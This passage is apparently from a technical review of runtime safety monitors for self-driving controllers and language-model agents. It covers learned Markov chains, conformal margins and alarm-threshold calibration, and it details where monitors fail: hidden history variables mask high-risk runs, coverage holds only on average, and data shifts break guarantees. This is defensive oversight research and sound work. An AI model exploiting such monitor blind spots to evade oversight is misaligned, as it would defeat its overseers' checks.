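Here n_ij is the number of transitions from i to j, n_i is the total number of transitions from i, and k_i is the number of permitted next states. If a state has four permitted next states, one of them hazardous, and none of ten recorded transitions led to the hazard, smoothing gives the hazard a probability of 1/14, or 7.1%. If none of 1,000 recorded transitions had led there, the probability would be 0.1%. Smoothing avoids treating a permitted transition as impossible just because it hasn't been recorded, but it can also overstate the risk in rarely visited states.

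Some rules have deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds once a yellow light and a stop line are ahead. ProbGuard tracks these deadlines by adding a countdown to the state. The countdown starts when the light turns yellow, resets if the car stops, and leads to a "violation" state if time runs out.

A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates, for each state, the probability that the agent will stay safe. At runtime, ProbGuard intervenes if this probability is below a required value, θ. A θ of 0.9 corresponds to a risk threshold of 10%, and a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. A check of the household agent took less than 50 milliseconds with stored results and an average of 430 milliseconds with a fresh calculation.

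### ProbGuard on simulated roads

Wang and colleagues first tested ProbGuard with Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written code and contains no language model. They learned a chain from 30 runs for each of seven scenarios that led to a crash or a breach of traffic law, and measured how long before the violation the monitor raised an alarm. They compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. The table gives average warning times in seconds, with REDriver at its most cautious setting.

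| Rule | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | ProbGuard, θ = 0.5 | ProbGuard, θ = 0.7 | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop for red light (scenario 2) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| No collision (scenario 3) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Stop for red light (scenario 4) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Stop for red light (scenario 5) | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
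| No collision (scenario 6) | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| Yield in traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **False alarm rate on safe runs** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** | **Not reported** |

ProbGuard raised an alarm before every violation at all three settings. But the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a setting where it also raised an alarm on every safe run, so its alarms there could not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. Only the θ = 0.3 setting had no false alarms. Three of its seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, and the shortest came 0.01 seconds before, much less than the tenth of a second ProbGuard needs for one check. At this setting, ProbGuard gave a longer warning than REDriver in two scenarios, a shorter one in three and the same in two.

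The 0% is also weak evidence because the safe runs came from six scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent observation, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

The false alarms at θ = 0.5, where an alarm means that the estimated risk has passed 50%, raise doubts about the estimates. If the estimates were right, at least half of the runs that triggered an alarm would end in a violation. Since 75% of safe runs triggered one, there would be at least 75 unsafe runs for every 100 safe ones, so at least 43% of all runs would be unsafe. That may be true of scenarios designed to provoke violations, but not of ordinary driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to errors in the learned chain.

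### Halting or re-prompting a household agent

In the second test, a GPT-4o-mini agent at temperature zero controlled a simulated household robot. When the estimated probability of staying safe fell below θ, ProbGuard either halted the agent or re-prompted it with a warning. The warning listed the rule that might be broken, the current state and the transition that made a violation likely, so that the agent could change its plan.

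As a baseline, the last column of the table shows the share of tasks the agent would complete if a monitor halted tasks at random often enough to reach the same unsafe rate.

| Intervention | Unsafe tasks | Completed tasks | Completed with random halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 42.6% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 31.2% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 7.6% |
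| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 20.6% |

The strictest halting policy removed 94% of unsafe outcomes, but also 82% of completed tasks. Halting did better than chance at every setting, so the risk estimates were informative. It lost roughly one completed task for each unsafe outcome it prevented. Re-prompting at the same θ lost less than half a completed task for each one prevented, because a warned agent could still finish the job safely, but it left more than five times as many unsafe outcomes as halting did. A developer would therefore prefer to halt when a violation is irreversible and to re-prompt when it is minor.

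### Thirty runs instead of 185

Wang and colleagues also calculated how many runs would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the calculated safety probability is within 10 points of the true one. Driving required between 185 and 1,016 runs per chain, and the lower figure matches the formula for direct estimation above. The household agent, with smoothing and a stronger guarantee, required between 530 and about 100,000. They used 30 runs in both tests and say they aimed to see whether the monitor is useful with little data, not to certify it. By the formula for direct estimation, 30 runs guarantee an error of no more than 25 points.

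The requirements vary so much because a small error in one transition probability can cause a large error in the risk. In the driving chains, the car stays in the same abstract state in more than 99.9% of control cycles, so the risk depends on the rare exits. Suppose that in each cycle the car has a 2 in 100,000 chance of crashing and an 8 in 100,000 chance of finishing its trip. Its risk of crashing before it finishes is then 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. If the true chance of crashing in each cycle is 4 in 100,000, the risk is 33%, so an error of 0.002 percentage points in one transition probability causes an error of 13 percentage points in the risk.

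Guaranteeing accuracy under smoothing would have taken an impractical number of driving runs, so the team used plain counts for driving and accepted a narrower guarantee that covers only the property the monitor checks. Plain counts bring back the assumption that an unrecorded transition can't happen.

### AgentGuard's online model

ProbGuard's chain stays fixed during use, but AgentGuard, the prototype with hand-defined states from the first section, updates its model while the agent works. Koohestani uses a Markov decision process, a Markov chain in which the agent chooses actions. AgentGuard records which action the agent chose in each state and how often each result followed, so the model separates the agent's decisions from the unpredictable behaviour of the agent's tools.

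A logging function reports every transition to a background process, which updates the counts and periodically passes the model to Storm, a model checker. The developer specifies in a separate file which quantities to calculate, such as the probability of success or the expected number of steps until the task ends. If a result crosses a limit, the program can alert a human or trigger an automatic response.

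In a Markov decision process, the probability of success depends on the agent's choices, so developers have to interpret these results with care. AgentGuard calculates the maximum probability, which assumes the agent makes the best choice every time. Suppose a repair succeeds 80% of the time if the agent runs the tests first and 20% of the time otherwise. The maximum is 80%, but an agent that runs the tests first only 25% of the time will succeed 35% of the time. For a safety limit, the maximum probability of a violation is the cautious figure, because it assumes the agent makes the worst choices.

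Koohestani applied AgentGuard to RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools, and showed that the parts work together. The paper gives no false alarm rate, miss rate or comparison of predicted and actual outcomes, so it is not evidence that the estimates are accurate. Koohestani also notes that repeatedly checking the whole model could become slow for complex agents. A follow-up paper, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), replaces the hand-defined states with ones learned from recorded runs.

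### What a missing history variable does

A learned chain treats all visits to a state as equivalent, however the agent got there. This is the Markov assumption, and an agent can easily violate it. Suppose the file-clearing agent renames "output" in 20% of runs and only lists files in the other 80%. Either way, it then enters the state "cleaning up", where it may delete an important folder.

| Earlier action | Share of runs | True risk | Risk according to the chain |
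|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed "output" | 20% | 45% | 13% |
| Only listed files | 80% | 5% | 13% |

The chain pools all visits to "cleaning up", so its risk estimate there is the average, 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 5%, or 13%. The estimate just after the rename is also 13%, even though the chain has a separate state for that moment, because every path from there leads through "cleaning up", where runs with and without a rename share one state. A monitor with a threshold of 20% would never raise an alarm, although a fifth of runs have a risk of 45%.

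As with the missing backup record in the first section, more runs would only make the average more precise. Sample-size guarantees limit the difference between the learned transition probabilities and the true average ones, but here the true average is itself misleading. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover errors from an inadequate choice of states. Sampling directly from a saved state avoids the problem because each continuation starts with the agent's full history.

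Comparing the chain's overall prediction with reality would not reveal the error either, since 13% of all runs do lose a file. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) found a similar problem using artificial data. It generated 15 sets of runs in which the next state depended on both the current state and the one before it, then fitted ordinary chains to them. A check that compared predicted and actual times to success accepted all 15 chains. A second check, which tested whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state is known, rejected all 15. This second check would also catch the error in the rename example, given enough runs, but not if the rename had happened ten steps earlier. The paper did not test its method on recorded runs of real agents.

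A predicate for whether the agent has renamed a folder would separate the two cases. But each added predicate can double the number of states, so ten predicates allow up to 1,024, and the same runs must provide data for all of them. Of 30 runs, only about six would include a rename, which is too few for a precise estimate.

### Ranges and learned states

A monitor can allow for scarce data by using a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated aircraft landings, two moving robots and a board game. The ranges are wide where data is scarce, and the monitor reports the highest risk compatible with all of them. In one of the robot tests, a monitor with single values underestimated the risk on almost half the runs, usually slightly, while the monitor with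 ranges almost always overestimated it. In another robot test, each estimate took about 20 milliseconds with ranges and 1.8 milliseconds with single values.

The ranges account for having too few runs but not for missing variables. Skurka and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the ideal ones as data grows, but only if the model contains the right states. That guarantee no longer applied when they withheld some variables from the learner. In the board game, the cautious monitor then underestimated the risk on some runs, but in the other tests with withheld variables it mostly stayed cautious.

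An algorithm can also work out which parts of the history matter. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to sort an agent's actions and their results into categories. A learning algorithm then arranges the recorded runs in a tree, with a separate branch for each distinct history, and merges branches whose continuations look alike. In the rename example, it would keep two versions of "cleaning up" if the runs gave clear enough evidence that the two versions end differently.

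Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learned models from 20 runs of a hacking agent on each of 12 vulnerable machines. In 20 runs of the file-clearing agent, only about four would include a rename, so the algorithm could easily merge the two versions by mistake. The team used its models to explain the agent's strategies and pass those strategies on to smaller language models, but did not test the models as a source of alarms.

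## What do conformal methods guarantee for stochastic controllers?

A learned Markov chain gives misleading risk estimates when its states leave out something important. Conformal prediction depends less on the quality of the model. It measures how wrong a predictor was on past runs and uses those errors to add a safety margin to the next prediction. The margin covers the actual error at a chosen rate, such as 95%, for any predictor and any error distribution. But this rate is an average over all situations, so a monitor can meet it and still fail in the dangerous ones. The guarantee also applies only while new runs resemble past ones.

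Most of this research concerns controllers, which are programs that steer physical systems such as cars and aircraft.

### Setting the margin

Suppose a self-driving car predicts how close it will come to an obstacle. Its clearance is how far it stays outside a required safety zone, and a negative clearance means that it entered the zone. A developer can set a margin for 95% coverage by split conformal prediction:

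1. Collect a calibration set of 99 past runs, separate from the runs used to train the predictor.
2. For each run, subtract the actual clearance from the predicted one. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Sort the errors and take the 95th smallest as the margin.
4. Subtract the margin from each new prediction, and raise an alarm unless the result is above zero.

If the margin is 0.5 m, a predicted clearance of 0.8 m leaves 0.3 m and passes, while one of 0.4 m leaves −0.1 m and triggers an alarm.

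If the new run is like the past ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all 100 errors. It exceeds the margin only if it is one of the five largest, which has a probability of 5%. With n calibration runs and an allowed failure rate of δ, the margin is the error with rank

p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If p is larger than n, no finite margin is large enough. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 runs, and a 99% guarantee needs 99.

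These numbers are lower than the 59 and 299 clean runs in the earlier table because the conformal guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a particular set can fall below the guaranteed average. With 99 runs, the true coverage is between 91% and 98% for nine out of ten calibration sets. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the margin covers at least 95% of new runs could set it to the largest error from 59 runs, as in the table.

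### Turning a rule into a number

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "for the next ten seconds, the clearance is always above zero". Each trajectory gets a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. The absolute value shows how far the trajectory is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the rule.

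For an "always" rule, the robustness value is the lowest value over the period, so predicted clearances of 2.1, 0.8 and 1.5 m give 0.8 m. "Eventually" takes the highest value, "and" takes the lower of two, and "not" reverses the sign. If a rule combines a distance with a speed, "and" compares metres with metres per second, so the designer's choice of scale affects the size of the result, though not its sign.

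The file-clearing agent has no such natural distance from losing a file, so methods that control risk over language-model runs need some other score.

### One margin or one for every step

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to monitor a robustness value. In both, a neural network predicts the system's future states from the run so far. The direct method calculates the robustness value of the predicted trajectory and subtracts one margin, as in the car example. The indirect method puts a margin around each predicted state, then calculates the worst robustness value that those margins allow.

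The indirect method shows which part of a rule is at risk and when, but it needs far more data. To keep the total failure rate at 5% over 200 steps, it allows each step a failure rate of only 0.025%, which takes at least 3,999 calibration runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) later removed the need for so many runs. Its method divides the error at each step by the largest error seen at that step in separate data, and keeps only the largest result from each run. One margin then covers all the steps, and 19 calibration runs are enough for a finite margin at 95%.

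Lindemann and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated F-16 aircraft avoiding the ground. The rule required the aircraft to stay at or above 750 m for the next two seconds, or 200 steps. With 5,680 calibration runs, the direct margin held in 96 of 100 test runs. Neither method approved a run that then broke the rule. The indirect method gave lower robustness estimates, partly because its formula uses the largest of the 5,680 errors at every step.

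The second test used two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator. Each had 200 calibration runs, which was too few for the indirect method.

| Controller and rule | Margin held, out of 100 | Approved runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Controller 1, stay near the lane centre | 95 | 1 |
| Controller 2, stay near the lane centre | 95 | 0 |
| Controller 1, return soon after drifting | 98 | 1 |
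| Controller 2, return soon after drifting | 92 | 2 |

The result of 92 is compatible with true coverage of 95%, given the small samples. Because the network predicts states rather than robustness values, the team could use it for both rules without retraining. The counts do not show how many safe runs failed the check.

### Many futures from one state

The direct method predicts one future for each state and uses the same margin for all of them, but a stochastic system's outcomes vary more from some states than from others.

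Suppose that from state A, the car clears the safety zone by 1 m in 90% of runs and enters it by 0.5 m in the other 10%. From state B, it always clears the zone by 0.4 m. A predictor of the average clearance gives 0.85 m for A and 0.4 m for B. With a margin of 0.5 m, the monitor raises an alarm for B, where the car never enters the zone, but not for A, where it enters in 10% of runs.

*Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) instead predicts an interval for the robustness values that could follow from a state. An interval covering 90% of outcomes runs from the 5% quantile, the value that 5% of outcomes fall below, to the 95% quantile. It would be −0.5 to 1 m for state A and a single point at 0.4 m for state B. The monitor labels a state safe if the whole interval is above zero, unsafe if the whole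 interval is below zero, and risky if the interval includes zero.

To train the monitor, the team simulated 50 runs from each of thousands of states. A neural network learned the quantiles using a loss function that penalises overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 5% quantile, the loss per unit of error is 0.95 when the guess is too high and 0.05 when it is too low. The average loss is lowest when 19 outcomes lie above the guess for every one below it.

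The network's intervals may still be too narrow or too wide, so the method corrects them with a calibration set. For each calibration run with robustness value y, it calculates

E = max(q_low − y, y − q_high)

where q_low and q_high are the ends of the predicted interval. E is positive if y falls outside the interval and negative if it falls inside. The method then chooses a correction from the sorted values of E, as in the car example, and moves both ends outwards by that amount. A correction of 0.2 m changes an interval of 0.1 to 1.5 m into −0.1 to 1.7 m, and the state's label from safe to risky. A negative correction narrows the interval.

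The monitor avoids slow simulation at runtime because each prediction takes microseconds on a graphics processor, but generating the training data took up to about 20 hours. In tests on simulated anaesthesia, a heated tank, buildings with several heated rooms, and networks of genes, coverage was close to the 90% target. The intervals were on average 34% wider than the ranges found by extensive simulation, and 170% wider in the worst case, which was one of the anaesthesia rules. For that rule, the monitor labelled 14.5% of states risky when they were clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and wrongly labelled 2.5% of states safe.

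### When the average hides the failures

Cairoli and colleagues set out to cover 90% of the outcomes from every state, but their method guarantees 90% coverage only on average over states. Suppose 5% of the car's states lie near the edge of the safety zone. A margin could hold on every run from the other 95% of states and fail on every run from that 5%. Overall coverage would then be 95%, which meets the guarantee, but the monitor would be wrong in the states where its answer matters most.

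With a 95% guarantee, at most 5% of all runs both pass the check and violate the rule, because this can happen only when the margin fails. The guarantee does not limit the miss rate, because if 5% of all runs are unsafe, the monitor could miss every one of them. It also does not limit the risk of a run that has passed. If only a tenth of all runs pass the check, half of those could be unsafe.

No method can guarantee coverage for every individual state from a finite sample without assumptions about the distribution. Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues (2025) therefore tested two partial remedies in *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity*.

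The class-conditional method calibrates safe and unsafe runs separately. Whether a run is safe isn't known in advance, so the monitor combines the two resulting intervals. Unsafe runs have negative true values, and with a 90% target, the combined interval covers the true value in at least 90% of them. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the interval includes negative values, it misses at most 10% of unsafe runs on average.

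The local method gives more weight to calibration runs that started near the current state, so the margin can be narrow where the predictor is accurate and wide where it isn't. The monitor has to calculate this margin during the run, and the guarantee for each state is only approximate.

The first figure in each table cell is the share of states that the monitor labelled risky when they were clearly safe or clearly unsafe. The second is the share it wrongly labelled safe.

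| Test | Same correction everywhere | Class-conditional | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 0% / 3.5% | 6.5% / 0% | 1% / 0.5% |
| Moving agents, distance | 27% / 4% | 60% / 0.5% | 26% / 5.5% |
| Moving agents, time | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| Heating, one of four rooms | 0% / 0% | 99% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The class-conditional method nearly eliminated the dangerous errors, but in two of these tests it left almost every state without a definite label. Violations were rare in the data, so the intervals had to be very wide to cover most of them. For one gene, the average width was infinite. Local calibration worked well for anaesthesia but did not reduce the dangerous errors in monitoring distances between moving agents.

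### A driving monitor built on a vision-language model

Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, combine the two remedies. Their monitor uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to decide whether a car's planned path would cause a collision. It works as follows:

1. The model receives an image from the front camera with the planned path drawn on it, and a question about whether the path is safe.
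2. A simple classifier reads the model's internal activity just before it answers and estimates the probability that the path is unsafe.
3. The monitor sets provisional thresholds for the labels "safe" and "unsafe", giving more weight to past images that produced similar internal activity.
4. A separate set of past images provides a correction to each threshold.
5. The monitor keeps every label that it cannot rule out, and raises an alarm if "unsafe" is among them.

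The monitor may keep both labels, which means the result is inconclusive. The guarantee holds on average for each label, so with a 90% target, at least 90% of unsafe paths should trigger an alarm. The rate could be lower for some types of scene.

The evaluation covered two models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2. It used 15,321 simulated images from scenarios involving sudden braking, pedestrians on the road, and walls, all absent from the calibration data.

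| Version | Qwen: unsafe paths caught | Qwen: false alarms on safe paths | Cosmos: unsafe paths caught | Cosmos: false alarms on safe paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own yes-or-no answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Same correction for both labels | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |
| Separate labels, no local weighting | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Full method | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |
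| Full method without the classifier | 99.2% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

The full method came close to the 90% target, but it raised alarms on about half of the safe paths. About 16% of the test images showed unsafe paths, so roughly three in four alarms were false. Almost all alarms would be false in ordinary driving, where collisions are much rarer. The full monitor kept both the "safe" and "unsafe" labels for about a third of the images. Marques and colleagues suggest that such cases could trigger a different response from a clear "unsafe".

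Calibration sets the threshold but doesn't make safe and unsafe paths easier to tell apart when their scores overlap. If many unsafe paths have a low predicted probability of collision, the threshold must be low enough to catch them, and many safe paths will exceed it too. The table also doesn't show that local weighting improves the trade-off between catching unsafe paths and avoiding false alarms. The version without it caught fewer unsafe paths but raised fewer false alarms, and it might have matched the full method if given a stricter target.

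Two features of the test limit what its coverage figures mean. First, the study's 40,455 images came from 90 drives through 30 scenarios, and the 15,321 test images came from only some of these. Neighbouring images are nearly identical, so the results are less certain than they would be with 15,321 independent images. Second, the study labelled a path unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds without replanning caused a collision. A real car replans as it drives and might avoid some of those collisions, so the label does not match the risk of letting the car continue.

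### What exchangeability requires

All these guarantees assume that the data are exchangeable. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) defines this as every ordering of the data being equally likely. In the car example, the new error is therefore equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, and the guarantees need no further assumption about the distribution.

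A changed controller can break exchangeability. If a software update makes the car brake later, the predictor may become too optimistic, and the old margin of 0.5 m may hold in 80% of runs instead of 95%. A new environment can have the same effect, for example if the calibration runs were all on dry roads and the car now drives in rain. The margin is calculated only from old runs, so the calculation can't reveal either change.

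The monitor's own interventions also change the data. If the developer collected the calibration runs without a monitor, the guarantee still applies to the first check of a new run, because until then the run has developed as the old ones did. If the monitor then makes the car brake, the car enters states that may be rare or absent in the calibration set. The developer also can't observe what would have happened without the intervention. A developer who later recalibrates using only the runs that passed will have no data on the predictor's errors in the states that triggered alarms.

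Successive states of the same run depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable with states drawn independently. Cairoli and colleagues applied the monitor to each state of a 20-step run in both their 2022 and 2025 papers. The monitor's intervals followed the changes in robustness well but were sometimes slightly too narrow or too wide.

The coverage is also less certain because some calibration runs depend on each other. In the 2025 paper, Cairoli and colleagues calculate that 50,000 calibration runs keep the true coverage between 89.6% and 90.3%, with 99% confidence. But the runs come from only 1,000 states, 50 from each, and runs from the same state share the network's error for that state. In the worst case, each state counts as only one observation, and the range widens to about 88% to 92%.

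### Allowing for a limited shift

Zhao and colleagues widen the margin to allow for a limited change in conditions. One of their measures of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. If this distance is at most ε, an event with a probability of 98% in the old conditions has a probability of at least 98% − ε in the new ones. To keep the failure rate at δ, the monitor therefore uses the error with rank

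p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

With 99 calibration runs and a 95% target, this gives the following margins:

| Largest shift allowed for (ε) | Margin |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95th smallest error |
| 2% | 97th smallest error |
| 4% | 99th smallest error (the largest) |
| 5% or more | No finite margin |

More calibration data would not help in the last row. If 5% of new drives are in rain and none of the old ones were, we cannot tell from the old data how large the errors in rain could be.

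In an F-16 example, Zhao and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the random variation in altitude from 3 feet to 3.5 feet. They aimed for 80% coverage and allowed for a total variation distance of 14.2%. This allowance widens the margin from the 1,601st to the 1,885th smallest of 2,000 errors. Over 50 repetitions, the direct method reached 80% coverage only with the wider margin. With an allowance this large, a 95% guarantee would have been impossible.

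The developer also has to know how large the shift could be. In a test with a simulated robot arm, Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs in each of the two settings. A developer who has 800 runs from the new setting could use them for ordinary calibration instead. The wider margin is more useful when new data is scarce and the developer has another reason to believe the shift is small.

### Adjusting the margin over time

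An adaptive method doesn't need a limit on the shift. It updates the margin after each run, using

new margin = old margin + γ(e − δ)

where e is 1 if the margin failed and 0 if it held, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With δ = 5% and γ = 0.1 m, each failure widens the margin by 9.5 cm and each success narrows it by 0.5 cm. One failure therefore balances 19 successes, which is a failure rate of 5%. If the margin always stays between 0 and 2 m, the failure rate over 1,000 runs must be within two percentage points of 5%, even if the conditions keep changing.

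This guarantee is weaker than the original one, because it covers the average over a long period and not the next run. After a sudden change, a margin of 0.5 m could fail about fifteen times in a row before it reached 2 m. Many of these failures would be harmless, since the margin can fail when the car is still far from the obstacle, and the monitor adjusts the margin after those too. But each adjustment requires the actual clearance from the run, and the monitor can't observe that if it made the car brake.

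## How can alarm thresholds be calibrated for language-model agents?

Language-model agents have no natural robustness value, so their monitors usually check a score after every step, such as another model's estimate of how likely the run is to be going wrong. To limit false alarms, a developer sets the threshold from the scores of past safe runs, which again assumes that new runs are exchangeable with old ones. Checking repeatedly makes false alarms harder to limit, because each check is another chance for one.

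### Repeated checks

Suppose a monitor checks the file-clearing agent ten times per run and wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps. If the errors are independent, a safe run has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 20 checks, the chance is 64%.

Errors within a run are often related, because an unusual project may look suspicious at every step. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the range of false alarm rates per run that are possible for a given rate per check, however the errors are related. With ten checks that each have a 5% false alarm rate, the rate per run could be as low as 5%, if the same runs trigger false alarms at every check, or as high as 50%, if no run triggers more than one.

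Developers can avoid modelling this dependence by recording only the highest score in each safe run. A run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so this one number accounts for all ten checks. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that plan engine maintenance. Its thresholds missed a 5% target for needless interventions when calibrated on separate time windows, but met it on both engine datasets when calibrated on whole trajectories.

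The right unit for calibration depends on what a false alarm interrupts. If an alarm only blocks one command, the unit can be a step. If an alarm halts the run, the unit is the run. If the agent may attempt a task several times and any alarm sends the task to a human, the unit is the task, and its score is the highest score across all attempts.

Thresholds need this calibration even when the probabilities are accurate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a verifier, a model that scores another model's work, correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. In 10,000 runs, about 50 of the 9,900 low-scoring runs succeed, and so do about 50 of the 100 high-scoring ones. A monitor that flags every run with less than a 1% chance of success will therefore flag about half of all successful runs.

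### One threshold for the whole run

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use the same threshold at every step. Their scores measure safety, so a low score triggers an alarm, but the method works the same way for a danger score:

1. Collect n safe runs and score each one after every step.
2. Record the highest danger score in each run.
3. For each possible threshold λ, calculate R̂(λ), the share of these runs whose highest score exceeds λ.
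4. Choose the lowest λ that keeps false alarms within a limit ε.

Schirmer and colleagues compare two rules for the last step. Conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to average error rates, chooses the lowest λ for which

[n/(n + 1)] R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

The added 1/(n + 1) counts the new run as if it were a false alarm. With 99 safe runs and a 5% limit, at most four of those runs may exceed the threshold, because (4 + 1)/100 is 5%.

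The high-probability rule chooses the lowest λ for which

U(λ, n, δ) ≤ ε

where U is an upper confidence bound on the true false alarm rate, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound is too low. With 99 safe runs and δ = 5%, an exact binomial bound allows only one run above the threshold. Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly more cautious bound, called Hoeffding-Bentkus, which allows none.

Let R(λ̂) be the true false alarm rate of the chosen threshold. The guarantees are then

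Conformal risk control: E[R(λ̂)] ≤ ε

High-probability rule: P(R(λ̂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Like the guarantee for the cars' conformal margins, the guarantee from conformal risk control holds only on average over possible calibration sets. In the example with 99 runs, the actual false alarm rate would be above 5% for about 45% of those sets. The high-probability rule reduces this share to at most 5%, but it sets a higher threshold, so the monitor misses more unsafe runs.

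### The minimum number of safe cases

The most cautious threshold the data can support is the highest score among the safe calibration cases. This threshold is too low if more than 5% of all safe cases would exceed it. That can happen only if every calibration case came from the lower-scoring 95%, which has a probability of at most 0.95ⁿ for n independent cases. As with the bound from clean runs, this probability first falls below 5% at 59 cases. If up to 10% of safe cases may exceed the threshold, 29 cases are enough. Having enough cases makes it possible to set a threshold, but does not ensure that the monitor will catch unsafe cases.

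Gao encountered this minimum when testing a monitor on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents use business software through a browser. The monitor was fairly good at ranking runs by how likely they were to fail, but the calibration data contained only 23 independent safe cases. Even a threshold set at the highest of the 23 scores had up to a 31% chance of being too low for a 5% limit, and up to a 9% chance of being too low for a 10% limit. The 95% confidence requirement allowed at most a 5% chance, so Gao's procedure set the threshold to infinity and the monitor never raised an alarm.

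Gao reports this as an abstention because a "0% false alarm rate" would suggest that the monitor had worked. At 95% confidence, 23 cases can support a limit no lower than about 12%. Conformal risk control needs only 19 cases for a 5% limit, so it would have produced a threshold, but without a guarantee for that particular calibration set.

### Evidence that accumulates

A single threshold responds to the worst score and ignores the rest of the run. Sadhuka and colleagues' method, E-valuator, uses the whole sequence. It assumes that scores follow one distribution, p₁, on runs that will succeed and another, p₀, on runs that will fail. After each step, it calculates how much more likely the scores so far are on a failing run:

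M_t = p₀(s₁, …, s_t) / p₁(s₁, …, s_t)

Suppose a verifier labels each step "good" or "bad". It labels 20% of steps bad in successful runs and 60% in failing runs, and the labels are independent. The ratio starts at 1. Each bad label multiplies it by 0.6/0.2, or 3, and each good label multiplies it by 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. After the labels bad, good, bad and bad, the ratio is 13.5. Another bad label raises it to 40.5.

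To keep the false alarm rate at or below α, the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit. The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which for a run that will succeed is

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any step) ≤ α

On a successful run, each step multiplies the ratio by 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 on average, so the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 unit can't expect to end with more than 1, whatever rule they use for stopping. If they stop on reaching 20 units, they can get there at most 5% of the time, because more frequent wins would by themselves raise the expected amount above 1.

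A measure of evidence with this property is called an e-process. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) explains that the simpler Markov's inequality gives the same bound at one fixed time, and Ville's inequality extends it to all times. The monitor can therefore check after every step without knowing how long the run will be or correcting further for repeated checks.

In the example, a monitor with a threshold of 20 would raise a false alarm on 2.6% of successful ten-step runs and catch 72% of failing ones. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first bad label would interrupt 89% of successful runs.

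The false alarm rate is below 5% partly because the run ends after ten steps and partly because the ratio often jumps well past 20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a developer who commits to a maximum run length can use a lower threshold, but that the false alarm rate may exceed the intended limit if monitoring continues past that length.

E-valuator resembles Wald's sequential test, which with 5% error rates would stop once the likelihood ratio reached 19. Wald's test would also clear a run early if the ratio fell low enough, whereas E-valuator keeps checking until the run ends or triggers an alarm.

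### When the monitor has to learn the ratio

Developers rarely know the two distributions, so E-valuator estimates the ratio from labelled runs. For each step, it trains a simple classifier to predict the probability of success, f_t, from the scores so far. It then calculates

M̂_t = [(1 − f_t)/f_t] × [π/(1 − π)]

where π is the share of runs that succeed. If 80% of runs succeed and the classifier predicts a 50% chance of success, the ratio is 1 × 4 = 4. It reaches 20 when the prediction falls to one in six.

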